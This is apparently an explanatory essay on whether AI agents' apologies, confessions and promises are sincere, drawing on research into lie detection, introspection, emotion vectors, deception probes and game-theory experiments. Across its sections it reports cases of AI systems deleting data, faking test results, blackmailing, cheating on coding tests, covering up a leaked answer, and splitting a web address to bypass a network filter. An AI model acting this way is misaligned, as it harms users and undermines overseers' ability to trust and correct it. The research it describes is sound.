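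Even a good unprompted report is mainly evidence that the system detected the damage and disclosed it. The system might have disclosed it because the user was bound to find out, and it could cause the same damage again the next day. The published cases also cannot show how often agents disclose their mistakes, because nobody reports a deletion they haven't noticed.

### Getting a model to admit what it is hiding

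To detect lies, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues in 2023 asked models a fixed series of yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the pattern of answers that lying models gave. The method worked on some models and kinds of lies outside its training data, but the classifier had learned from models that researchers had instructed or trained to lie. Like ten Brinke's cues, it relied on side effects of lying that may not appear in a different speaker. Researchers now more often try to detect deception from a model's activations or train the model to answer direct questions honestly.

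In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, questioned models after they had acted against their instructions or their developers' wishes. OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception in more than 85 percent of its answers to follow-up questions.

A year later OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow each answer with a separate confession, reporting whether it had obeyed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, so admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That average includes answers with nothing to confess, so the share of actual faults it missed was higher. OpenAI attributed many of the misses to the model not recognising that it had done anything wrong,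 a problem that training it to be willing to confess cannot fix.

Li and colleagues tried a simpler method on GPT-4.1. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two training examples from each, one in which the assistant answered correctly and one in which it answered falsely. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly. After training the model on these 770 examples, they gave it four longer tasks with secret instructions, such as to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, or to share the user's location with an outside email address. The model was also told to keep them secret.

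The trained model almost always admitted to a hidden goal when it had one, while the original model never did. The trained model falsely reported a hidden goal in at most 1 percent of the runs where it had none. On a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, questioning scored 0.98 after the training and 0 before it. The trained model revealed less about what the goal was. The questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task.

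Two further results limit what such a confession shows. The trained model described what its instructions had told it to do, whether or not it had managed to do it. Li and colleagues had taught it to admit misconduct, but it still pursued the hidden goals about as successfully as before, so a model that confesses frankly may do the same thing again. The model could also read its secret instructions in its context, whereas an agent that deleted files by mistake has no text stating the real cause.

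Starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking open ones worked best, while starting with an open question about the secret led to more denials and refusals. Questions about harm worked worst, possibly because post-training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful. A user might therefore learn more by asking "Did you do anything I had not asked for?" than "Did you do anything harmful?" Since a closed question also suggests its own answer, it should come after the neutral request for an account.

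Users also need to distinguish a denial from a refusal. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asks models whether their last response stated anything inaccurate or left out key facts. It counts an answer as a confession only if the model admits doing so. It counts defending the response as consistent with company policy as standing by it, and puts declining to judge the response in a separate category.

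Newer methods deal with behaviour that a model learned in training and cannot read in its context. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) presents a method that adds a small set of weights to make a model describe its own hidden behaviour. The method detected all seven behaviours tested, while an earlier one missed some and consistently reported wrong ones instead. The new method roughly halved the rate of these false confessions, but they remain a problem. It also requires access to the model and its training data, which a developer or auditor may have but an ordinary user does not.

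### Whether a model can know why it acted

A model can answer honestly about its motives only if it is willing to and has some access to what caused its behavior. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this access at Anthropic by placing a known state inside a model. He recorded the model's activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them back during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought.

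Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions. In one example it detected the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it was not simply reading its own output. Some of its other remarks, such as that the thought seemed "overly intense", may have been embellishment. Lindsey says failure is still the norm, although the most capable models he tested did best, and newer ones may do better.

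Such tests also need trials without an injection, because otherwise a model that always answered "yes" would look perfect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, tells the model in the prompt that half the trials are controls, and scores noticing an injection separately from naming the right concept. An agent that apologizes can likewise be right that something went wrong but mistaken about what it was.

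Another of Lindsey's experiments tested a model's claims about its intentions. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also added the activations for "bread" to the model's processing before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It was therefore using some trace of its earlier state, and not just the text, to judge what it had meant to write. But the trace could mislead it, since Lindsey had chosen the word both times.

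Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because no accusation or apology has shaped it yet. But it can leave out the real cause. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and the rates may differ for current ones. Still, if an agent wrote "the user told me not to touch this" just before a deletion, it could hardly claim afterwards to have overlooked the instruction. An agent that wrote no such line may also have noticed the instruction.

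### Telling a lie from an invention

A model lies about its motive if it represents the real reason and gives another one in order to mislead. It can also give a false reason without representing the real one, by producing a plausible explanation. Psychologists call this confabulation, and people do it too. In a well-known 1970s experiment, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost none thought its position had mattered.

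A language model can give a wrong account of how it did arithmetic. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel calculations, one for the approximate total and one for the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had nothing to gain from misleading anyone. The school method is how people usually explain addition in the text it learned from.

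"I panicked" could have a similar origin. People who make a disastrous mistake under pressure often say they panicked, so a model is likely to continue a confession with that phrase whether or not anything like panic took place. The false statement about backups is also ambiguous. Lemkin thought the agent might have made it up or might not have known about the recovery options. The fake data and fake test reports that he says the agent produced earlier look more like deception, because they hid faults in its work. But calling them lies would still require evidence that the agent had registered the faults, such as a test result it had read that showed them.

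Changing the model's incentives can help distinguish a concealed reason from an invented one. A model that is hiding its reason should reveal it more often in a copy of the conversation that removes any cause for hiding it, such as an instruction to keep a secret. A model that invented its reason has no hidden one to reveal, and its answer is more likely to vary with the wording of the question or to follow whatever explanation the user suggests. Neither pattern is conclusive, since a model can repeat one stock explanation consistently.

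Researchers could also test the stated cause without relying on the model's word. If they had a saved copy of the Replit session and a harmless duplicate of the database, they could restart the agent many times from just before the deletion command, letting its query return nothing in half the runs and the normal records in the rest. If the agent ran the command equally often in both, the empty result did not cause the deletion and the explanation was wrong. If it ran the command mainly after an empty result, that part of the explanation would be supported. Whether "panic" was the right word for the agent's state would depend on its activations at the time.

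## Looking at internal activity during the misdeed and the apology

Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when it saw an empty database. Anthropic has since found an activation pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to the concept "panicked". The pattern became active in a similar situation, when the model had to make someone a channel moderator, searched for the name and got the result "No users". Replit's agent may have had no such pattern, but the way to find out would be to examine its activations.

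Activations disappear after a model replies, but anyone with the model's weights and a saved transcript can recompute them by running the text through the model again. Days after a deletion, a developer can therefore examine the model's activations from the moment it happened. People who run models with public weights can do the same, but Baude could not because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private.

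Internal activity is the closest AI counterpart to leakage, because activations can carry information that a calm apology leaves out. The comparison is loose, since reading activations takes special tools and is more like reading a brain scan than watching a face. Models also have some control over their activations. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models copied out a sentence after being told to think about an unrelated word, and they represented that word more strongly than when told not to think about it.

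### How Anthropic built the emotion vectors

An emotion vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to an emotion concept. Anthropic built its vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five steps.

1. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, including "guilty", "remorseful", "regretful" and "sorry".
2. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so a story about guilt had to convey it through what the character did, thought and said.
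3. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each one. They started at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
4. They averaged the results for all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. What remains is whatever distinguishes guilt from the other emotions.
5. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions in which its activations varied, and removed those directions from every vector. This reduces the influence of features that have nothing to do with emotion.

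Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers. If the guilt stories average (5, 3) and all the stories average (4, 1), the difference is (1, 2). If neutral dialogues vary mainly in the first number, perhaps because it tracks how formal the text is, removing that direction leaves (0, 2). Researchers can then measure how far the activations for any new text point in the remaining direction. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

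The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In a user's message about taking Tylenol, changing only the dose from safe to life-threatening made the fear vectors more active. Similar emotions also had similar vectors, and "remorseful", "regretful", "sorry" and "guilty" fell into one cluster. Anthropic doesn't find this grouping surprising, since an analysis of the words alone might produce the same one.

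### What happened when researchers changed the emotion

A vector that is active during misconduct might not cause it. To test whether it does, the researchers used steering, or adding the vector to the model's activations as it runs. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5 percent as large as a typical activation at that point in the model.

In one test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail. In another test, the model had to write a program that added up lists of numbers faster than any honest solution could. It could cheat with a shortcut that worked on the test lists but would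 fail on others.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5 percent with "desperate" strongly suppressed (−0.1) to about 70 percent with it strongly amplified (+0.1). Increasing "calm" over the same range reduced cheating from about 65 percent to about 10 percent.

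In the researchers' example, the model that cheated under "desperate" steering wrote with no sign of emotion. It worked through the problem methodically, then applied the shortcut after checking only ten numbers in each list. When they steered it away from "calm", it cheated just as often but wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Someone reading both transcripts for signs of distress would have noticed them only in the second.

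This is good evidence that an internal state can affect what a model does without showing in its words. It is weaker evidence for anything like leakage, because nothing suggests that the model was trying to hide desperation, and the researchers added the extra desperation themselves. But they also found that the "desperate" vector was naturally more active in the versions of the scenario that produced the most blackmail, which makes it more likely that the vector also matters without steering.

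These experiments measured blackmail, cheating, flattery and the model's preferences. None tested whether strengthening "remorseful" makes a model repair damage or avoid repeating it, which is the largest gap for judging apologies.

### Whose emotion the vectors track

Anthropic found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. Readings taken just before a reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotion in the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. A high "sorry" reading just before an apology may therefore show only that an apologetic reply is coming, whether sincere or performed.

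The model also uses the same vectors for other characters. When a user asked for a monologue by a fictional AI that had developed its own goals, the "guilty" vector was active throughout, although Claude had done nothing wrong by writing the scene. The vector was most active where the character admitted to strategising around its purpose.

The researchers also built separate vectors for the emotions of the other person in a conversation. When they steered Claude with the vector for an angry other person and gave it the message "Hi, Claude.", it apologised for the inconvenience, although nobody had complained. Of the vectors for the speaker's own emotions, the closest to this one were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". The similarities were only about 0.33 to 0.36, where 1 means the same direction, but some of the "sorry" activity in an apology to a furious user could come from the user's anger.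 This overlap may also help explain why the models that Alnasser and colleagues tested apologised more when users challenged them more strongly.

Remorse should last longer than the sentence that expresses it, so the researchers also looked for an emotional state that persists while a character talks about something else. They generated dialogues in which a character felt a specified emotion but might express it, hide it, discuss a neutral topic, tell a story or talk about someone else's feelings. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, to identify the emotion from 15 options. On dialogues held back from training, the probe was right 76 percent of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39 percent of the time when the topic was neutral, compared with 6.7 percent for guessing.

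The probe failed on ordinary documents. The passages that activated it most contained little recognisable emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The model could also read a description of what the character felt at the start of each dialogue, but an agent that has deleted someone's files has no such description in its context.

The researchers therefore found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant, though one could exist in a form their probes can't detect. A model can also reread earlier text, so it might recompute the relevant emotion when needed instead of storing it. In that case, an agent could respond to its earlier mistake throughout a long conversation without any continuous feeling about it, and would stop once the mistake dropped out of its context.

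### Emotions that a speaker does not express

Anthropic's search for hidden emotions produced another set of vectors, described in an appendix. The researchers generated dialogues in which a character felt one emotion and displayed another. In one, Cameron is desperate after missing a promotion but calmly tells a colleague that the person who got it is a good fit for the job. They averaged the activations for each concealed emotion, as they had with the stories.

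The resulting vectors, which the researchers call emotion deflection vectors, were most active when a speaker denied or avoided an emotion that fit the situation. The anger vector responded to people saying "I am not angry" when they had reason to be. Steering with these vectors made characters deny their feelings. For instance, a man whose creditor had threatened to kill him answered, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man."

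Researchers also tested messages attacking Claude, including one from a user who blamed its terrible advice for ruining a project. Claude usually replied calmly. During these replies, the anger deflection vector was active, but the ordinary anger vector was not. This resembles Darwin's example of an angry man whose face reveals the anger he is hiding.

However, steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on blackmail. If the anger vector represented real but hidden anger, strengthening it should probably have made the model more aggressive. The researchers conclude that it represents an emotion that is plausible but not expressed. That could describe someone who is hiding their fury, but also someone who has been insulted and doesn't mind. The vectors also responded to some very positive messages, and the researchers do not know why.

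Anthropic warns that training a model not to express negative emotions might leave the underlying representations in place and teach it to conceal them. That habit could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. The paper did not test this prediction. A developer who rewards contrite apologies would run a similar risk, because the reward depends on the wording and a model can earn it without changing whatever led to the deletion.

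### Activity during the misdeed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the internal activity of early versions of the model as they misbehaved. The researchers used emotion vectors and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so a name such as "guilt" is their interpretation.

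In one training task, the model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool. It decided to empty the files instead. As it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The model was planning an action at the time, not writing an apology, so a contrite writing style can't explain the activity.

This case is still a poor example of remorse. The feature was active before the model emptied the files, and it did not stop the model. Emptying them was also a valid solution to the task. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model in such cases would teach it to ignore limits it represents as moral.

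Guilt was not the model's typical state before a destructive act. The researchers collected real cases in which the model had acted without permission in ways that were hard to reverse, such as deleting files or changing a live database. They cut off each transcript just before the act and had the model continue it repeatedly under different kinds of steering.

| Steering towards | Deliberation | Destructive acts |
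|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personality traits, such as "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

The same pattern appeared without steering. On average, vectors for positive emotions were more active just before a destructive command than before a harmless pause to think, while vectors for negative emotions and careful traits were less active.

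This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which "calm" prevented blackmail and cheating. The reason may be that the harms arose differently. The model blackmailed and cheated after reasoning under pressure, and desperation pushed that reasoning towards extreme options. It took the destructive actions without stopping to think, and a relaxed state made it less likely to stop. So no single emotion works as a warning sign for every kind of misconduct.

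The findings give some meaning to Claude's statement that it deleted Baude's files through "carelessness". The word would be a fair description if "cautious" and "analytical" were unusually inactive before the deletion and the model barely deliberated, but not if the model deliberated carefully and a faulty tool then deleted the wrong folder. A developer could check this by rerunning the transcript, although a difference that holds on average may not be clear in a single case.

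A model can also represent an act as dangerous and still carry it out. In another case, a feature for unsafe code was active while Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it did not have permission to use. When researchers strengthened that feature, the model often refused to continue, and when they weakened it, the model used ordinary means for the task instead. Anthropic suggests that a weak signal can lead the model to consider a forbidden option, while a strong one triggers a refusal. An active feature of this kind therefore suggests that the model represented the danger, but not that it was close to stopping.

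### Activity during excuses and apologies

A model's excuse may be true of one part of its conduct and misleading about another. In a case from the Anthropic card, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote too broad a search and saw the answer anyway. No worrying features were active as it wrote the search, which suggests that seeing the answer was an accident. It then submitted the answer without disclosing the leak, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

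When the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, features related to rationalising theft and "just following orders" became active. An investigator needs to check each part of an excuse against the activity at the time it describes, because someone who looked only at the activity during this reasoning might conclude that the model had invented the accident, and someone who looked only at the activity during the search might miss the cover-up. Anthropic had not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

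The card also describes activity during an apology. A user asked Mythos Preview a simple question, but the tool it needed returned no output. The model tried 847 times to get around the problem. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose near the end as the model repeatedly redrafted an apology for being unable to answer. So the "sorry" vector can rise during an apology for something that was not the model's fault, but this example can't show whether it rose because the model regretted failing or because it was writing apologetic text.

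Later models provided more cases in which the visible text differed from the internal activity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, used a tool that translates activations into short plain-language descriptions. In one test, the model was told not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split a web address into pieces that the filter would not recognise. The tool described this as a trick to bypass the filter.

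In another test, the model described a missing image in detail, and the tool repeatedly described the model as fabricating. This kind of evidence could help distinguish a lie from an honest invention, because it suggests that the model represented its description as false while giving it.

The case closest to an insincere apology involved a writer who became furious about errors in a draft. In its visible reasoning, the model accepted the complaints as "legitimate craft criticisms". For the same passage, the tool described the user as manipulative and abusive, and the assistant as having "been caving to pressure". A listener would probably doubt a person's concession if they knew the person was privately thinking this.

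But someone abusive can still be right about the errors. The descriptions may also be wrong, since Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate and that its output is not a reliable record of a model's thoughts. At most, the case suggests that the model associated the conversation with abuse and with giving in, which doesn't establish whether it believed the draft contained errors.

Tools like this may become more important as models get better at controlling their visible reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

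### How well deception probes work

An investigator can't use emotion vectors to check whether an apology's account is true. Deception probes come closer, because researchers train them on examples of honest and deceptive text. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reproduces one such probe, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built in 2025 for Llama 3.3 70B. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer of the model, and a high total indicates deception.

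The results depend heavily on the model. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tested probes on deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80 percent on those with more than 7 billion, and above 90 percent on versions trained to reason. They also repeatedly removed a direction that separated honest from deceptive text and searched for another, finding between 20 and nearly 100 depending on the model. A probe that uses one direction therefore uses only part of the available information.

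A probe also needs a threshold score above which it flags text as deceptive. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest text. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that monitoring requires, as *AgentDecept* (2026) found with AI agents.

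| Test | AUROC | Deception caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, several kinds of deception | 0.96–0.999 | 95–99% | 1% of ordinary chat replies |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | 0.979 | 56.8% | 2% of neutral turns |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 1% of neutral turns |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification, concealment or equivocation | 0.943 | 35.9% | 2% of neutral turns |

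Even a false-alarm rate of 2 percent is high for an agent that takes many turns. If each of 50 honest turns had an independent 2 percent chance of setting off the alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64 percent.

The *AgentDecept* probes also show that probes can detect deception without leakage. The agents in this test ran on Google's Gemini, but the researchers read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. Those activations can't contain any private state of Gemini's, so the probes must have picked up signs of deception in the transcripts themselves, as a careful reader might.

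*Telling FIBS* (2026), which tested agents that carried out hidden sabotage during their work, gives stronger evidence that probes can add to what a reader sees. With false alarms held to 1 percent, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than either a language model reading the transcript or the agent's own reports. On one large Qwen model, the probe's advantage over the transcript reader was 25 to 28 percentage points. Probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family.

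The same study tested a situation similar to a user pressuring a model into an apology. The researchers asked a model exam questions to find out what it believed, then pressured it to change its answers. They tested whether probes could detect if the new answer matched the original belief, with the model's written reasoning left out. A similar probe might show whether a model that writes "you're right, I deleted the wrong folder" believes it, but it would not show whether the model regrets the deletion.

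Probes trained on one kind of deception may miss another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance. The best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each kind improved it by 0.108. The researchers made those matches after seeing the results, however. An insincere apology might contain no false statement of fact, so a probe trained on factual lies could easily miss it.

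### Guilt, or the concept of guilt

A model, like a novelist, can represent guilt without feeling any. This objection applies especially to the "guilty" vector, because researchers built it from stories about guilty characters and it becomes active when Claude writes fiction. If the objection is right, finding the vector active during an apology is no better evidence of remorse than finding the word "guilty" in the apology's text.

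Anthropic accepts much of this but argues that calling the vectors mere character simulation understates their importance. The model does its work by playing a character, the assistant. When the "desperate" vector is active in that role, it can change what program the model writes or whether the model sends a threatening email. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor whose understanding of a character's feelings affects the performance. The comparison is limited because users only ever deal with the assistant, whereas an actor stops playing the character after the show.

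This reply works better for desperation than for guilt, because the steering experiments showed what desperation does. A functionalist would need similar evidence about guilt. The file-emptying case shows at most that the guilt feature can become active when the model considers breaking an implied rule. The results with the unsafe-code feature suggest that a related signal can stop a bad act if it is strong enough. We still lack evidence that guilt features lead a model to admit or repair harm.

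People also disagree about whether a state must last to count as remorse. Anthropic suggests that persistence may be the wrong test for a system that can recall earlier text whenever it needs to. That is reasonable within one conversation, but it doesn't help us judge a promise about next month.

None of these experiments address whether the model feels anything, as Anthropic acknowledges. Someone who believes remorse requires conscious distress could accept every steering result and still deny that Claude has ever been sorry. For that person, even a guilt feature with all the right causes and effects would only make the model behave like someone who feels remorse.

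### How to compare meant and performed apologies

An experiment could test whether a pattern only produces apologetic writing or also affects conduct. It could again compare two versions of an agent, one trained to check folders before deleting anything and the other trained only to apologise well.

1. The researchers run an identical transcript, containing the deletion and a full apology, through both versions. Since every word is the same, any difference in activations must come from the versions themselves and not from the wording.
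2. They measure "guilty", "remorseful" and "sorry" at the deletion, when the damage becomes clear, during the apology, and when the agent next has to delete something. If the apology reflects something like remorse, the activity should begin once the damage is clear and return at the next deletion.
3. They take the same measurements on other texts: an apology by a character in a story, condolences to someone whose dog has died, and an apology to an angry user who is mistaken. A pattern that is just as strong in these texts reflects apologetic language or the user's mood.
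4. They weaken the pattern through steering but keep the words of the apology unchanged. In the same conversation, they then give the agent a chance to restore the files and another folder to clean up. They also try strengthening the pattern in the version that learned only to apologise.
5. They repeat the steering with random vectors of the same size, in case any disturbance would make the agent less careful, and then test new incidents and a different model.

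If weakening the pattern makes later messages less contrite but leaves the agent's conduct unchanged, the pattern mainly controls style. If weakening it also makes the agent put less effort into restoring the files and check fewer folders, the pattern has some of the effects that remorse has in people.

A difference between the two versions could be due to habit alone, since an agent can learn to check folders as a driver learns to check a mirror, without reacting to the harm it caused. The researchers would therefore need to look at behaviour they had not trained, such as whether the agent tells the user about other files it may have damaged, or becomes more careful with commands unrelated to folders. If weakening the pattern also reduced those behaviours, habit would be a much less convincing explanation.

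## Testing whether the apology follows fault and the promise is kept

Most users cannot look inside a model, but they can watch what an agent does. If its apologies respond to wrongdoing, it should apologise more often when it was at fault than when it was not. If its promises are reliable, its behaviour should improve after it makes them.

### Apologies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologized when they were at fault and kept their promises. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Players received penalty points, so lower scores were better.

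| Moves (first player, second player) | Conventional penalties | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Both defect | 6, 6 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |

In the conventional version of the prisoner's dilemma, points are penalties. If the partner cooperates, a player receives 2 points for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If the partner defects, the player receives 10 for cooperating and 6 for defecting. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the partner does, yet two defectors are worse off than two cooperators. A player who defects against a cooperator has benefited by harming the other and has something to apologise for.

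The researchers told each agent what both agents had done in the first round, which the agents did not play themselves. Each agent then decided whether to apologise and, if so, wrote a message of up to 30 words. It also picked a reason for its decision from a list that included remorse, trust repair and politeness. The agents saw each other's messages and reasons before choosing their next moves. The two agents in a game always ran on the same model.

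Some agents learned only the outcome of the current round. Others also received a description of one earlier round, including who had apologised after it. The team ran every combination of conditions ten times. These runs and a second experiment on compensation produced 8,640 game records.

Setting the outcome in advance meant that every model faced the same wrongs. The drawback is that the agents apologised for moves they had never made, whereas ten Brinke's students described wrongs they had committed.

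### Whether the apology follows fault

The team compared how often an agent apologised after exploiting its opponent with how often it apologised after being exploited. The gap would be 100 percentage points for an agent that apologised for all its own defections and never for its opponent's, and zero for one that apologised equally often in both situations.

With one round of history supplied, the gap was 95 points for GPT-5.5 and 97 for Gemini. For Claude it was 14, and for Mistral it was minus 11, because Mistral apologised more often to an opponent that had just exploited it than to one it had exploited. Without any history, Claude's gap widened to 37 points, while Mistral apologised every time in both situations. In this game, an apology was therefore good evidence of defection if it came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but no evidence if it came from Mistral.

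Claude's apologies depended on who had apologised before. After its own defection, it apologised in about 70 percent of games if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but in only 23 percent if it alone had, even though its fault was the same in both cases. It may have been reacting to an opponent that never apologised back, or continuing a pattern it saw in the text.

Claude may also have misunderstood the game at times, which would have prevented it from matching its apologies to its faults even if it was willing to admit them. In the prompts, "Option A" meant defection and "Option B" meant cooperation, but some of Claude's messages treated Option A as the cooperative choice. In one game it apologised for playing Option B and proposed that both agents cooperate by playing Option A.

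### Whether better conduct follows the apology

Ufeoshi and colleagues measured follow-through by whether the agent cooperated on its next move. The rates below combine games with and without history.

| Model and what had just happened | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, after its own defection | 73% | 41% |
| Claude, after both defected | 79% | 51% |
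| Claude, after its opponent exploited it | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral, after both defected | 49% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, after its own defection | 96% | Too few cases |
| Gemini, after its own defection | 99% | Too few cases |

An apology from Claude was a fairly good sign that it would cooperate if it had defected, but a bad sign if it had been the victim, although in that case it had no fault to correct. Mistral's apologies after mutual defection were an even worse sign, since it cooperated almost twice as often when it did not apologise.

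These results don't show that apologising changed what the agents did. The agents chose when to apologise, and whatever led to the apology could also have affected the next move, so Ufeoshi and colleagues describe the results as associations. The supplied history is an obvious candidate, because an agent that reads about a friendly earlier round might both apologise and cooperate more. It can't be the whole explanation, since the differences for Claude and Mistral ran in the same direction in games without history. Only an experiment that assigned apologies at random could show whether they had an effect.

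GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost every defection, so there are too few defections without an apology for a comparison. At least in this game, recipients could still have relied on either model to cooperate after apologising, but they often did not. After a defection and apology, the wronged copy of the same model cooperated 66 percent of the time for GPT-5.5 and 46 percent for Gemini.

The agents' stated reasons were no better at predicting cooperation. When a Claude agent had defected and chose trust repair as the reason for its decision about whether to apologise, both agents cooperated on the next move in about 74 percent of games. When a Mistral agent chose the same reason after defecting, both agents cooperated in 23 percent of games and both defected in 49 percent.

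Some messages contained a definite proposal, which makes them easier to judge than a general expression of regret. One Claude agent suggested that both sides play Option B and then defected against an opponent that cooperated. The Claude agent that proposed "cooperating" through Option A then played Option A. The study correctly counts that as defection, but the agent did what it had said it would. Anyone checking a promise has to compare the later act with the act promised, and judge separately whether the act was good.

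### Apologies that cost something

Apologizing in words alone costs the speaker little or nothing in these games, so an apology that does cost something might be more believable. Economists and biologists call this a costly signal. It works when the cost is more than an insincere sender would gain. People seem to think about apologies this way, and in a 2009 study by Ohtsubo and Watanabe, they judged costly apologies more sincere.

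In their second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an apologising agent take on some of its opponent's penalty points. For example, an agent that had received 0 points while its opponent got 10 could take 5, so that both had 5. No agent took on any points after a round in which it had cooperated. After an agent had defected, the results varied widely.

| Model | Games in which it paid | Average payment | Cooperated after paying | Opponent cooperated after payment |
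|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 100% | 100% |
| Claude | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 60% | 3% |

Recipients could learn little from a payment about how the payer would behave. Gemini cooperated in all 22 games in which it apologised and paid nothing, so its apologies could not have been more reliable when it paid. Claude's may even have been less reliable with a payment. Both Claude agents cooperated in three of the 14 games with a payment and nine of the 16 without, though these numbers are small. Mistral always paid but still defected in 40 percent of the games.

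Gemini's payments may instead have influenced the recipient. Its opponents cooperated in all eight games with a payment but defected in 18 of the 22 without one. But Gemini decided when to pay, so the games with payments may have differed in other ways.

The model also lost little, if anything, because the points had no effect on anything that followed and the experiment ended after the next move. A person who pays compensation has less money afterwards, but nothing suggests that a model is worse off for holding more points in a finished game. Outside games, too, an agent that spends an hour restoring a user's files gives up nothing of its own that we know of, and if the company refunds the user, the company bears the cost. Restoring the files helps the user but doesn't guarantee that the agent will be more careful next time.

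### Promises between agents

An agent that breaks a promise may or may not have meant to keep it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tried to tell these cases apart by having groups of five agents play ten rounds of six different games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. If the agent already planned to break its promise, the announcement was insincere in Searle's sense, because the agent didn't intend to do what it promised.

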